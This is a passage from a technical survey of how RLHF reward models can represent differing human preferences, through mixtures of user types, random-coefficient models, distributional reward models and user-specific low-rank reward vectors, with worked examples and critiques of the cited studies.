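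Shen and colleagues train the router and the reward functions together by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. This is closely related to EM, because the gradient weights each type by its posterior probability for the comparison. They add a penalty that pulls the weights on the reward functions towards equality, so that no single function gets most of the weight. The reward functions are linear layers, or heads, on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters.

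The main tests used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR. HelpSteer2 has ratings for five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR has nine criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. The researchers turned the ratings for each criterion into comparisons, removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, and pooled the rest without labels. They fitted five heads for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR. They then gave the router 50 labelled comparisons per criterion and added a description of the criterion to the prompt.

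| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture, router reads the criterion | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Mixture, best head for each criterion | 81.1% | 92.1% |

The last row shows that the heads separated the criteria, although nobody had labelled them. One head got 96% of factual-accuracy comparisons right but only 13% of those about linguistic creativity. Choosing the right head was harder, and on RPR the router scored ten points lower than the best heads. Reweighting the heads with 16 labelled test comparisons per criterion instead gave an accuracy of 78.8% on HelpSteer2 and 89.7% on RPR. On RPR, a few labelled comparisons were therefore more informative than a written description of what the user wanted.

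It's less clear how much the prompt-dependent weights contribute. When comparing best heads, Shen and colleagues report that these weights improved accuracy over a fixed-weight mixture by 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2. For the full system, they report that the fixed-weight mixture scored 78.4% on RPR, but its scores on all nine criteria are identical to those they list elsewhere for a mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one set may be a copying error. With a larger reward model, the fixed-weight mixture scored 60.6% on RPR, below the single reward model's 62.2%.

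The large gain on RPR is also partly due to the training set, which deliberately pooled nine conflicting criteria. A single reward model scores much lower after training on this set than after training on ordinary preference data. When trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary preference data, the single model reached 80.0% on RPR and the mixture reached 81.1%.

### Methods with guarantees

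EM can get stuck at a local optimum, so theorists have looked for algorithms that provably find the types. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) starts by summarizing each user in a net-win vector. For each item, the vector contains the number of times the user preferred that item minus the number of times she preferred another item to it. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, most of which a user never judges, but the net-win vector has only 100 entries.

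Summarizing comparisons by net wins loses surprisingly little information. In the BTL model, the expected result of a comparison, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is 2σ(z) − 1 for a reward gap of z. This is roughly z/2 when z is small, so the expected results for all pairs are close to a linear function of the item rewards, which net wins capture. Wu and colleagues show that using net wins keeps the distance between two types about the same while shrinking the noise by a factor of about the square root of the number of items.

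The algorithm then applies spectral clustering. To remove more noise, it approximates the matrix of net-win vectors by one whose rank equals the number of types. It then groups users whose rows are close together. Finally, it fits an ordinary BTL model to each group, using comparisons that it held back from the clustering. Wu and colleagues prove that the fit is still accurate if a few users are in the wrong group.

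The guarantee assumes r user types of equal size, with r known, and rewards drawn independently and uniformly from a limited range. With m items and n users, the number of comparisons per type must grow like r × max(m, n), times logarithmic factors. The constants are large. For two types of 500 users each and 1,000 items, the stated condition requires about 340,000 comparisons per user and still allows 14% of each type to be placed in the wrong group. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning a dataset.

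Tensor methods use triples of answers. Let q_k(a) be the probability that type k picks the first response in pair a. The probability that a random user picks the first response in each of three different pairs a, b and c is

Σ_k η_k q_k(a) q_k(b) q_k(c).

These probabilities form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. If the types' probability vectors q_k are linearly independent, standard algorithms can recover the vectors and shares from it without a starting guess. Each user must answer at least three comparisons. The independence condition fails, for example, if two types have exactly opposite preferences and a third is indifferent, because the third type's probabilities are then the average of the other two's. Oh and Shah developed a tensor method for mixtures of this kind. According to Wu and colleagues, the number of comparisons it needs per type grows like r^1.5 m³, while net-win clustering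 needs only about r m to estimate the types' rewards, again up to logarithmic factors.

Both approaches suit a fixed list of items that many users judge, such as films, but in RLHF every prompt has its own responses and few people see each one. A natural substitute for the net-win vector is the sum of the feature differences between the user's chosen and rejected responses, which equals the net-win vector if each item has its own feature. The K-means baseline of Chidambaram and colleagues is a rougher version that averages the text embeddings of the responses a user chose and ignores the ones she rejected. Two users with the same tastes can therefore have very different averages because they saw different prompts.

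Clustering can also provide the starting point for EM, as *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) shows for rankings. Its algorithm converts each ranking into a list of pairwise results and clusters the lists. It then uses least squares to estimate each cluster's rewards from the log-odds of the cluster's pairwise results, and refines the estimates with EM.

### Choosing the number of types

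Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so we can't use that likelihood to choose the number of types. The natural test is to hold out some users, compute their posteriors over types from some of their answers, and check how well the mixture predicts their other answers. Statisticians also use criteria such as BIC, which penalizes each additional parameter. These are hard to apply to neural reward models, whose parameter count is a poor measure of how flexible they are in practice.

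Chidambaram and colleagues chose four user types because reward margins on validation data peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. Four matches the number of countries in one of their tests, but the other test had only three personalities. Choosing the number of types by validation score can therefore give a number that works well but differs from the actual number of groups.

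In Shen and colleagues' experiments, too few heads did more harm than too many. On RPR, which has nine criteria, accuracy was lower with one or five heads and fairly stable with more. Redundant heads mostly received low weights, but more heads made the router harder to train, and it needed more labelled examples. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. Extra types can still make results worse, as they did in one simulation with digital twins.

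### How the fit can fail

EM can converge to a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve, and a different start may lead to a better one. The most obvious start, K identical copies of the same model with equal shares, is the worst, because every user then has a posterior of 1/K for every type, so all copies receive the same updates and stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from K-means clusters, but they acknowledge that EM remains sensitive to the start and may converge to saddle points. Running EM from several starts and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood helps, but it takes a lot of compute when each type is a language model.

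A fitted model can have empty or duplicate types. If a type starts out fitting nobody well, users have low posterior probabilities of belonging to it, so its share shrinks and its reward model gets little data to improve on. Two types can also end up with the same reward function and split one group of users between them. This doesn't hurt predictions, but it makes their shares meaningless, because any division of the group between the two fits equally well. Checking for duplicates is therefore necessary before reading the shares as the sizes of social groups.

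**Types that reflect annotation style.** A mixture model can raise its likelihood by separating users on any stable difference in their choices, so a habit such as always clicking on the left response can become its own type. The model may also separate careful from careless annotators who share the same tastes, because it fits noisier choices with smaller reward gaps. If one type's rewards are roughly a constant multiple of another's, the two types more likely differ in care than in taste.

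The opposite mistake is to treat real disagreement as error. *RE-PO* (2025) assumes one true preference and gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that her label is correct. An observed choice then has probability pη + (1 − p)(1 − η), where p is the model's probability for that choice. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this is a mixture of a BTL model and its exact opposite, with the component drawn again for each answer. EM computes the probability that each label is correct and sets an annotator's reliability to the average over her labels. If an annotator has minority tastes and every choice she makes has p = 0.2, a reliability that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.69 after one round and 0.03 after four, with the reward model held fixed. The algorithm then treats her answers as evidence for the opposite of what she chose. A BTL mixture could give her a type of her own, but it could do the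 same for someone who had misread the instructions, because choices alone don't show whether an annotator has unusual tastes or is making errors.

When each user answers only a few questions, we often assign users to the wrong type. Suppose that two types are equally common, that we know their reward functions exactly, and that on every question one type picks the first response 70% of the time and the other 30%. If we assign each user to the more likely type, we get 30% of users wrong after one answer, 22% after three, 16% after five and 5% after fifteen. If the types instead pick the first response 55% and 45% of the time, we still get 35% wrong after fifteen answers. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as their number, and comparisons on which all types agree give almost no information about a user's type. In practice, we make more errors because we also have to estimate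 the reward functions from these uncertain assignments.

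## How can preferences vary continuously across a population?

A BTL mixture assumes that all users of a type have the same tastes. This is a strong assumption for a preference such as answer length, because many users probably want something between long and short answers. The random-coefficients model therefore replaces the list of types with a continuous distribution of tastes.

### Random weights

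As before, user u's reward is θ_u · φ(A), where φ(A) lists features of the response, such as its length and bluntness. The random-coefficients model treats her weight vector θ_u as a random draw from a distribution with density g. This is usually a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If X = φ(A) − φ(B), the probability that a random user picks A over B is

P(A over B) = ∫ σ(θ · X) g(θ) dθ.

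This is mixed logit, whose first application, according to the economist Kenneth Train, was to the demand for cars in 1980.

The mean μ describes the average user, and Σ describes how users differ. For example, if the weights on length and bluntness have a negative covariance, users who like long answers more tend to like blunt ones less.

If users' weights θ are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, the reward gap between two responses is also normally distributed across users. The gap is θ · X, where X is the difference between the responses' features, and it has mean m = μ · X and variance s² = XᵀΣX. The probability that a randomly chosen user prefers the first response is then the average of σ(m + sZ), where σ is the logistic function and Z is a standard normal variable. This is a one-dimensional integral however many features there are. If both responses are equally long,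 the length entry of X is zero, so users' different tastes for length don't affect the choice.

### Why varied preferences look weak

This average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic function is close to the normal distribution function Φ if we rescale it so that their slopes match at zero, which gives σ(z) ≈ Φ(z√(π/8)). The average of Φ(a + bZ) is exactly Φ(a/√(1 + b²)). Together, these give

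average of σ(m + sZ) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Suppose the mean gap is 1 and the standard deviation across users is 2. The square root is about 1.60, so the choice probability is σ(0.62), or about 0.65. If every user had a gap of 1, the probability would be 0.73. A single reward model fitted to this pair would give a gap of about 0.61.

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation." It happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Increasing the gap from 1 to 3 raises the probability of picking A by 22 percentage points, while decreasing it from 1 to −1 lowers the probability by 46 points.

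With normally distributed weights, attenuation never moves a choice probability across one half, so a majority still picks the response with the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues prove this for any distribution symmetric around its mean. But attenuation is stronger for responses that divide users more, so a single reward model can still rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose everyone gives C a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.5, while rewards for A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. Users then pick B over C 62% of the time, A over C 59% of the time, and A over B 55% of the time. If C makes up 80% of the responses drawn for comparison and A and B make up 10% each, a single model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks B above A, even though a majority prefers A.

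### Fitting the distribution

The likelihood depends on whether we know which answers came from the same user. For anonymous comparisons, we compute the integral above for each comparison and multiply the results. For panel data, we multiply the probabilities of a user's answers before averaging, as in the likelihood for user types, but the average is now an integral:

L(u) = ∫ Π_j σ(θ · X_j) g(θ) dθ,

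where X_j is the feature difference between the response she chose and the one she rejected in comparison j.

The panel likelihood contains information that the anonymous likelihood doesn't. Suppose again that the mean gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so 65% of choices are for A. If every user judges the pair twice, 72% give the same answer both times. If every user instead had a gap of 0.61, 65% of choices would still be for A, but only 54% of users would repeat their answer. Anonymous comparisons on many different pairs might also distinguish these populations, depending on further assumptions about the distribution.

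We usually have to approximate the panel integral by simulation. In maximum simulated likelihood, which Cameron (2021), in *Maximum Simulated Likelihood*, describes, an average over S random draws takes the place of the integral:

L̂(u) = (1/S) Σ_s Π_j σ(θ_s · X_j), with θ_s = μ + C z_s.

Each z_s is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and C is a matrix with CCᵀ = Σ. If we keep the z_s fixed, L̂ changes smoothly with μ and C, so we can maximize the sum of its logarithms with ordinary gradient methods.

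The simulated log-likelihood is too low on average, even though L̂ is unbiased, because the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. More draws reduce this bias. Users with many answers need more draws, since fewer weight vectors can explain all their answers. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing close to such weights, a set of 100 draws misses them 37% of the time.

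### What mixed logit can approximate

Economists often justify mixed logit by its flexibility. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proves that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as we like. In a random utility model, the unobserved part of utility can be any variation across users or occasions, not only Gumbel noise.

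A polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range, so the proof approximates each user's utility by a polynomial in the observed attributes of an option. A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so if we use powers and products of the attributes as features, each user's coefficients become her weights. Mixed logit also adds Gumbel noise, which the true model may not contain. Multiplying all the weights by a large number makes this noise small relative to the differences in utility, so it hardly changes any choices if exact ties have zero probability.

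The theorem requires utilities to be bounded and continuous, so that similar options have similar utilities. It also requires an upper limit on the number of options in a choice. More importantly, the theorem lets us choose whatever features and distribution of weights the approximation needs. A reward model with normal weights on a fixed set of features restricts both, so the theorem does not apply to it.

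*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that when the options and their features are fixed, random-coefficients models can approximate every random utility model if and only if the feature vectors are affinely independent. This means that no option's vector is a weighted average of the others', where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. With n options, affine independence generally requires at least n − 1 features.

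For example, suppose length is the only feature and a medium answer is halfway between a short and a long one. With linear rewards, each user's reward for the medium answer is the average of her rewards for the other two, so nobody can rank it first or last, except through noise in her choices. Giving the medium answer a bonus that is the same for all users would let some rank it first, but still nobody could rank it last. Adding squared length as a second feature lets some users rank it first and others rank it last.

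The same study tests four real products from a dataset of DVD sales, each described by two features. The model could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. No distribution of weights could make many buyers switch between products 1 and 3 when one of them was unavailable. A retailer relying on the model could therefore remove the wrong product from its shelves.

Reward models built on language models have thousands of features, and each prompt has few responses, so the models easily meet the condition for one prompt at a time. But the same weights have to fit a user's choices on all prompts, and a large dataset has far more responses than the model has features.

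### Why a good fit can be misleading

Even when a mixed logit model fits the choices well, its distribution of weights may be wrong. McFadden and Train's theorem establishes only that a good approximation exists. They acknowledge that it doesn't show which family of distributions to use, and that the data may not identify the parameters. If the features and distribution are exactly right and users make no random errors, the parameter estimates can even grow without limit, because larger weights then always improve the fit.

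Assuming that reward gaps are normally distributed can be seriously misleading. Suppose 90% of users have a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, and 10% have a gap of −4. A random user picks A 66% of the time, and picks it twice in a row 48% of the time. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 1.16 reproduces both figures. However, it implies that 23% of users prefer B, mostly mildly, when in fact 10% do so strongly. Its mean is also well above the true average gap of 0.5. A third answer from each user would only slightly help to tell the two distributions apart, since 35% of users in the true population would pick A all three times, compared with 37% under the normal distribution.

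The normal distribution can also be implausible in its tails. If the weights on factual accuracy have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 16% of users would have negative weights and so prefer less accurate answers. A lognormal distribution avoids this by allowing only positive weights, but its long upper tail gives a few users very large weights.

McFadden and Train test for unmodelled variation without fitting the full mixture, by adding artificial features to an ordinary logit model and checking whether they improve the fit. For a pairwise comparison with one varying taste, the artificial feature is ½X²(1 − 2p), where X is the feature difference and p is the fitted probability of picking the first response. With a positive coefficient, this term pulls the probability towards one half, especially for pairs that differ a lot, as attenuation does. A positive coefficient therefore suggests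 that users' weights vary. But a reward function with the wrong shape could produce a similar pattern, for example if everyone likes longer answers only up to a point.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Instead of giving users random weights, we can train a reward model to output a distribution of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning (DPL), and they propose two versions. In the first, the reward model outputs a mean μ(A) and a standard deviation s(A). The loss for a comparison in which a user chose A over B is

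−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

This is the negative log-probability that a random draw from A's normal distribution exceeds an independent draw from B's. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A's draw is higher 76% of the time. If A's standard deviation rises to 3, this falls to 62%.

In the second version, the model assigns probabilities p_i(A) to n evenly spaced reward values. The loss is

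−log [Σ_{i>j} p_i(A) p_j(B) + ½ Σ_i p_i(A) p_i(B)],

so ties count as half a win. This version can represent a response that some users love and others hate, by giving it two peaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions with Llama-2-7B in their 2023 jailbreak experiment. In the original data, most harmlessness comparisons used prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, so the prompts revealed whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The jailbreak test had 187 pairs of responses. The risk-averse models in the table scored each response by the 1% quantile of its reward distribution, which is the value that the reward exceeds with 99% probability.

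| Model trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than the single reward model did. The improvement came from risk aversion, which penalizes responses with a wide distribution. With normal distributions, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so a harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, while a safe one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2. The same penalty would lower the score of a harmless response that users disagree about. In the experiment, the variation came from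 deliberately mixed criteria, so the result doesn't show that DPL can detect differences between people.

DPL can also estimate how much a dataset's hidden variation matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the variance of the mean rewards across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions give a clearly lower r² for the combined data, but their values differ so much on the same data that r² is a poor absolute measure of disagreement. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers, presents detection as the method's main use and treats high variance as a reason to look at the data more closely.

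### What does the variance measure?

A response's high variance under DPL can come from inconsistent answers as well as from persistent disagreement between users. The DPL loss has no separate term for users' own inconsistency, so if all users have the same rewards and make BTL errors, DPL can fit their varying answers only with positive variances.

A single pair also cannot show which response is controversial, because the loss contains only the sum s(A)² + s(B)². Separating the two variances requires comparisons with other responses. A controversial response's win rates against both weak and strong alternatives will be closer to one half than would be predicted from its mean alone.

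DPL's most serious limitation is that it draws the two rewards independently. Suppose half of users love long answers and half hate them, and their rewards for a long answer are 3 and −3. A second long answer corrects one error in the first, which raises every user's reward by 0.5. If users choose without noise, all of them pick the corrected answer. Even with the correct mean and variance for each answer, DPL predicts that only 55% of users pick the corrected one, because it treats the comparison as if one random user had scored the first answer and another had scored the second.

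In a random-coefficients model, this problem does not arise. The covariance of users' rewards for A and B is φ(A)ᵀΣφ(B), and the variance of the gap between them is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The shared taste for length cancels out. DPL omits the covariance term, so the variances it fits are a compromise between those that best explain comparisons of similar responses and those that best explain comparisons of dissimilar ones. Its estimates therefore depend on which pairs are in the dataset.

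DPL can help find controversial responses and still mispredict choices between two of them. In a synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option was a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward was a if a was below 0.8. Above 0.8, the reward was 2a for half of users and 0 for the other half. DPL correctly assigned high variance to the options above 0.8. But the same half of users values all of these options, so a random user picks 0.95 over 0.85 with a probability of 75%, counting ties as half. Drawing the two rewards independently, as DPL does, gives 62.5% even with the true distributions.

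Later reward models have mostly kept the independence assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution of rewards, using the language model's probabilities for a fixed set of ratings. PURM (2025), one of several predecessors it cites, also predicts a distribution. The newer model's loss resembles that of categorical DPL, except that ties count as failures. Training also pushes chosen responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. An optional step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor the ratings to absolute quality.

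The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward model benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a BTL model with 27 billion parameters. But on the benchmark of human preferences, the BTL model scored 68.3% and the probabilistic one 63.9%. The models also started from different language models, so the comparison is little evidence of whether predicting a distribution helps. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low model confidence and several peaks as disagreement between annotators, but these benchmark scores don't test either interpretation. For a pair on which users split evenly, the model can fit the data perfectly by giving one response a middle rating and dividing the other's probability between the top and bottom ratings. It can fit the data equally well with the two responses swapped.

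### Types or a continuum?

Finite types are easier to interpret. We can describe a type roughly by reading the responses that its reward function ranks highest, whereas a covariance matrix is hard to summarize. But if tastes are continuous, the types may be artefacts. Suppose the weights on length are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so 68% of users have weights between −2 and 2, and weights near 0 are the most common. Two equally common types with weights of −2 and 2 would have the same mean and standard deviation, but would make the population look polarized.

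The number of parameters also differs. With d features and linear rewards, K types need Kd weights and K − 1 shares, while a normal distribution needs d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With ten features, this gives 32 parameters for three types and 65 for the normal distribution. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for a language model's last layer, three types need about 12,000 parameters and the normal distribution needs about 8.4 million.

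A common way to reduce the number of parameters is to assume that users differ along only a few underlying dimensions. Using three dimensions reduces the total to about 16,000. Each user is then described by three coordinates, similar to the short vectors that user-specific reward models fit. McFadden and Train report that in simulation studies, either a few underlying dimensions or a few types were enough to capture quite complex variation.

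Discrete types suit populations with separate groups, and a normal distribution suits those where most people are near the middle. If we don't know which kind of population we have, we can give each type its own normal distribution, so that users of the same type can still differ. This mixture could represent the small group with strong preferences that a single normal distribution misses, but we need enough answers per user to distinguish a separate group from a long tail.

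## How can a user's own reward function be inferred from a few comparisons?

If users differ along only a few dimensions, a developer can ask a new user a handful of questions, estimate her position on those dimensions, and predict her choices on other prompts. User-specific reward models do this, and they differ mainly in how they learn the dimensions and estimate a new user's position.

### A short vector for each user

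Most of these models have the form

r(A; u) = w_u · f(A) = w_u1 f_1(A) + … + w_ud f_d(A),

where f(A) is a vector of d features of the response, shared by all users, and w_u is user u's own vector of weights. This is the linear reward of the random-coefficients model with two changes. A neural network now learns the features from comparisons, and we estimate each user's weights instead of only their distribution.

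Suppose there are 1,000 users and the language model's last layer has 4,096 outputs. A separate linear reward function for each user would need about 4.1 million weights. With eight shared features, each a linear function of the 4,096 outputs, we need 32,768 weights for the features and 8,000 for the users. For a new user, we estimate only eight weights instead of 4,096, because the features are already known.

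The idea comes from recommender systems, as *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If a few underlying dimensions explain all the rows, the table is the product of a narrow matrix of user weights and a short matrix of item features. In RLHF, the items are all possible responses to all possible prompts, which are too many to list, so a neural network has to compute their features.

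### Three comparisons from one user

Let the features be length and bluntness, and suppose that each weight has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X_j is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison j, the most probable weights maximize

Σ_j log σ(w · X_j) − ½‖w‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ_j σ(−w · X_j) X_j.

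The estimate is a sum of the feature differences, each weighted by the model's probability of the opposite choice, so answers that are less likely under the model get more weight.

| Her choice | X (length, bluntness) | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| The longer of two equally blunt answers | (1, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
| A shorter but much blunter answer | (−1, 2) | (0.18, 0.56) |
| The much shorter of two equally blunt answers | (−2, 0) | (−0.33, 0.45) |

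The second choice could mean that she likes bluntness or short answers, so the estimate shifts toward both. The third choice reverses the sign of the length weight. It also lowers the bluntness weight a little, because a preference for short answers now explains part of the second choice.

The curvature of the objective gives approximate standard deviations of 0.67 for length and 0.78 for bluntness, so three comparisons narrowed the prior only modestly. There's still about a 31% chance that she prefers longer answers. Without the prior, the first choice alone would have made the estimated length weight infinite.

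### Learning the shared features

To learn the features, we need to know which user made each comparison. We minimize the BTL loss over the features and all user vectors at once. Three groups proposed this design at about the same time: Bose and colleagues; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

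With known features, estimating a user's weights is a logistic regression, which has no local optima worse than the global one. Learning the features and weights together is harder because the reward multiplies two unknowns. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was sensitive to its starting values. Their method, PReF, arranges users' choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It takes starting values from the matrix's singular value decomposition, which can approximate the matrix with a few dimensions. It then maximizes the likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. The penalty also helps to fix the scale, since doubling all features and halving all weights leaves every reward unchanged.

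Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so each user's reward is a weighted average of a few basis rewards. LoRe also divides each user's loss by the user's number of comparisons, so that prolific annotators don't dominate the features. Barreto and colleagues allow any weights. They warn that with too many features the model may become a separate reward model for each annotator, which would be useless for new users.

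Their main experiment used about 61,000 training comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with synthetic raters in place of people. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 raters who had not supplied training data, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their choices.

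For comparison, Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices and refitted only its last layer to the same ten comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the original. The pooled features apparently lacked the information that distinguished these raters, so the user labels were useful during training as well as afterwards.

The researchers also used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. They left out one at a time and gave the system 50 of its comparisons. The user-specific model matched or beat the single reward model in most cases. But the researchers had removed every pair on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the stand-ins disagreed more often than they would on ordinary pairs.

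On synthetic users, PReF needed five answers from a new user to outperform a standard reward model. In a human evaluation, people preferred its personalized responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. A single reward model for all users might also have picked better responses than the default, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of a user-specific one. Bose and colleagues also report better predictions for unseen users than earlier methods gave.

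### How many raters, and how many comparisons from each?

Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to spend a data budget. Suppose m raters each answer n comparisons, and we measure the average loss of a fixed user-specific predictor on these answers. For large m, with probability 1 − δ, the measured loss differs from the true loss over the whole population by at most about

√(2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within/n + V_between) / m).

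V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and V_between is the variance of raters' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce only the V_within term. If m raters each make n comparisons and the total k = mn is fixed, the variance part equals (V_within + n V_between)/k, which is smallest when n = 1. For example, with V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01, 100 comparisons from each of 100 raters give a bound about 4.6 times as large as one comparison from each of 10,000 raters.

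If each rater makes only one comparison, no two answers come from the same person, so we couldn't learn user vectors from the dataset. The formula assumes a fixed predictor that can already use the rater's identity. To cover adaptation, Barreto and colleagues have to give the model extra comparisons from each rater. The result is a good reason to recruit many raters, but not to ask each of them only one question. In their experiments, accuracy on new raters rose with the number of training raters.

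### Features from unlabelled comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for useful features in comparisons that have no user labels. They run a frozen model on 550,000 comparisons and subtract the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a reward function. For a new user, direction i gets a weight proportional to exp(−L_i), where L_i is the direction's average BTL loss on that user's comparisons.

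Luo and colleagues motivate this with a derivation that connects principal components to the BTL fit, but the derivation fails because it assumes that the embedding differences average to zero. Jensen's inequality then implies that the best weight vector is zero, whatever the principal components are, because log σ is concave. The weighting rule is also odd. A direction with a loss of 0.3 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one that predicts at chance, and because L_i is an average, a hundred consistent answers concentrate the weights no more than five do.

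The experiments are more encouraging. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions on parts of RPR, the dataset with criteria such as humour. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model as the base, the best direction got 96% of humour comparisons right, compared with 69% for a single reward function. For user-friendliness, the figures were 80% and 51%. They picked the best direction using the test data, which had little more than 80 comparisons per criterion. This inflates the figures, but not by enough to explain them, since the best of 100 independent random guessers would typically score about 64%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the humour scores were closer, at 95% and 89%.

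Luo and colleagues also report that using a small set of comparisons to weight the directions outperforms the single reward function. But the directions describe how the responses in a pair differ, and users may agree completely about some of them. Refitting failed in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to doubt that features learned without user labels will generally be enough.

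### Ideal points and prototypes

With an inner product, a user who likes longer answers always likes the longest one best. An ideal-point model avoids this by placing users and responses in the same space and giving a higher reward to responses closer to the user:

r(A; u) = −‖g(A) − a_u‖² = −‖g(A)‖² + 2 a_u · g(A) − ‖a_u‖².

The reward is −‖g(A) − a_u‖², where g(A) is the response's position and a_u is the user's ideal. When two responses are compared, the term −‖a_u‖² cancels, leaving twice the inner product of g(A) and a_u, plus −‖g(A)‖², which is the same for all users. If length is the only dimension and a user's ideal length is 2, answers of length 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of −1, 0 and −1. This user prefers the medium answer, and under this model no user can rank it last, whatever their ideal length.

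In *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each user's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, so a new user adds only K − 1 unknowns. A second version replaces distances with inner products and lets the user vector depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the shared-feature form.

For a simplified linear version of PAL, Chen and colleagues bound the excess loss on new users by a quantity of order

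√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

ignoring logarithms. N is the number of training users, m is the number of comparisons per user, and D is the dimension of the embeddings. The second term depends on K but not on D, so a user needs to answer more questions only if there are more prototypes. The first term comes from learning the shared parts and can be enormous. With D = 1,000, it falls below 1 only with more than a million training users.

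In practice PAL worked with far less data. On TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons, it predicted 91.6% of new users' choices from ten comparisons each, while a single model trained with DPO predicted 55.4%. But this version of the dataset defined preferences by length, with the majority preferring longer summaries and the minority shorter ones, so PAL only had to infer which group a user belonged to.

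The results on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, suggest that the benefit of personalization depends on the data. PAL outperformed the previous best model there even with one prototype, which means without personalization. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict annotation rules had removed most disagreement. When they tinted some images and created one group that preferred red and another that preferred blue, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

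### Inferring the vector with an encoder

All the methods above that fit a new user's weights have to solve an optimization problem for her. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an encoder to do this in one step. The encoder reads a user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution q over a hidden vector z. The reward model then takes both a response and z as input. For each user, training maximizes

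E_{z∼q}[Σ_j log σ(r(chosen_j, z) − r(rejected_j, z))] − β KL(q ‖ p),

where p is a standard normal prior and the KL divergence measures how far q is from it. With β = 1, this is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the user's answers, by the same inequality that justifies EM.

One unwanted solution to this objective is for the encoder to output the prior for every user. The KL term is then zero, and the reward model can ignore z and become a single reward model for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites Kim and Kim (2026) as showing that this collapse happens when users give little feedback.

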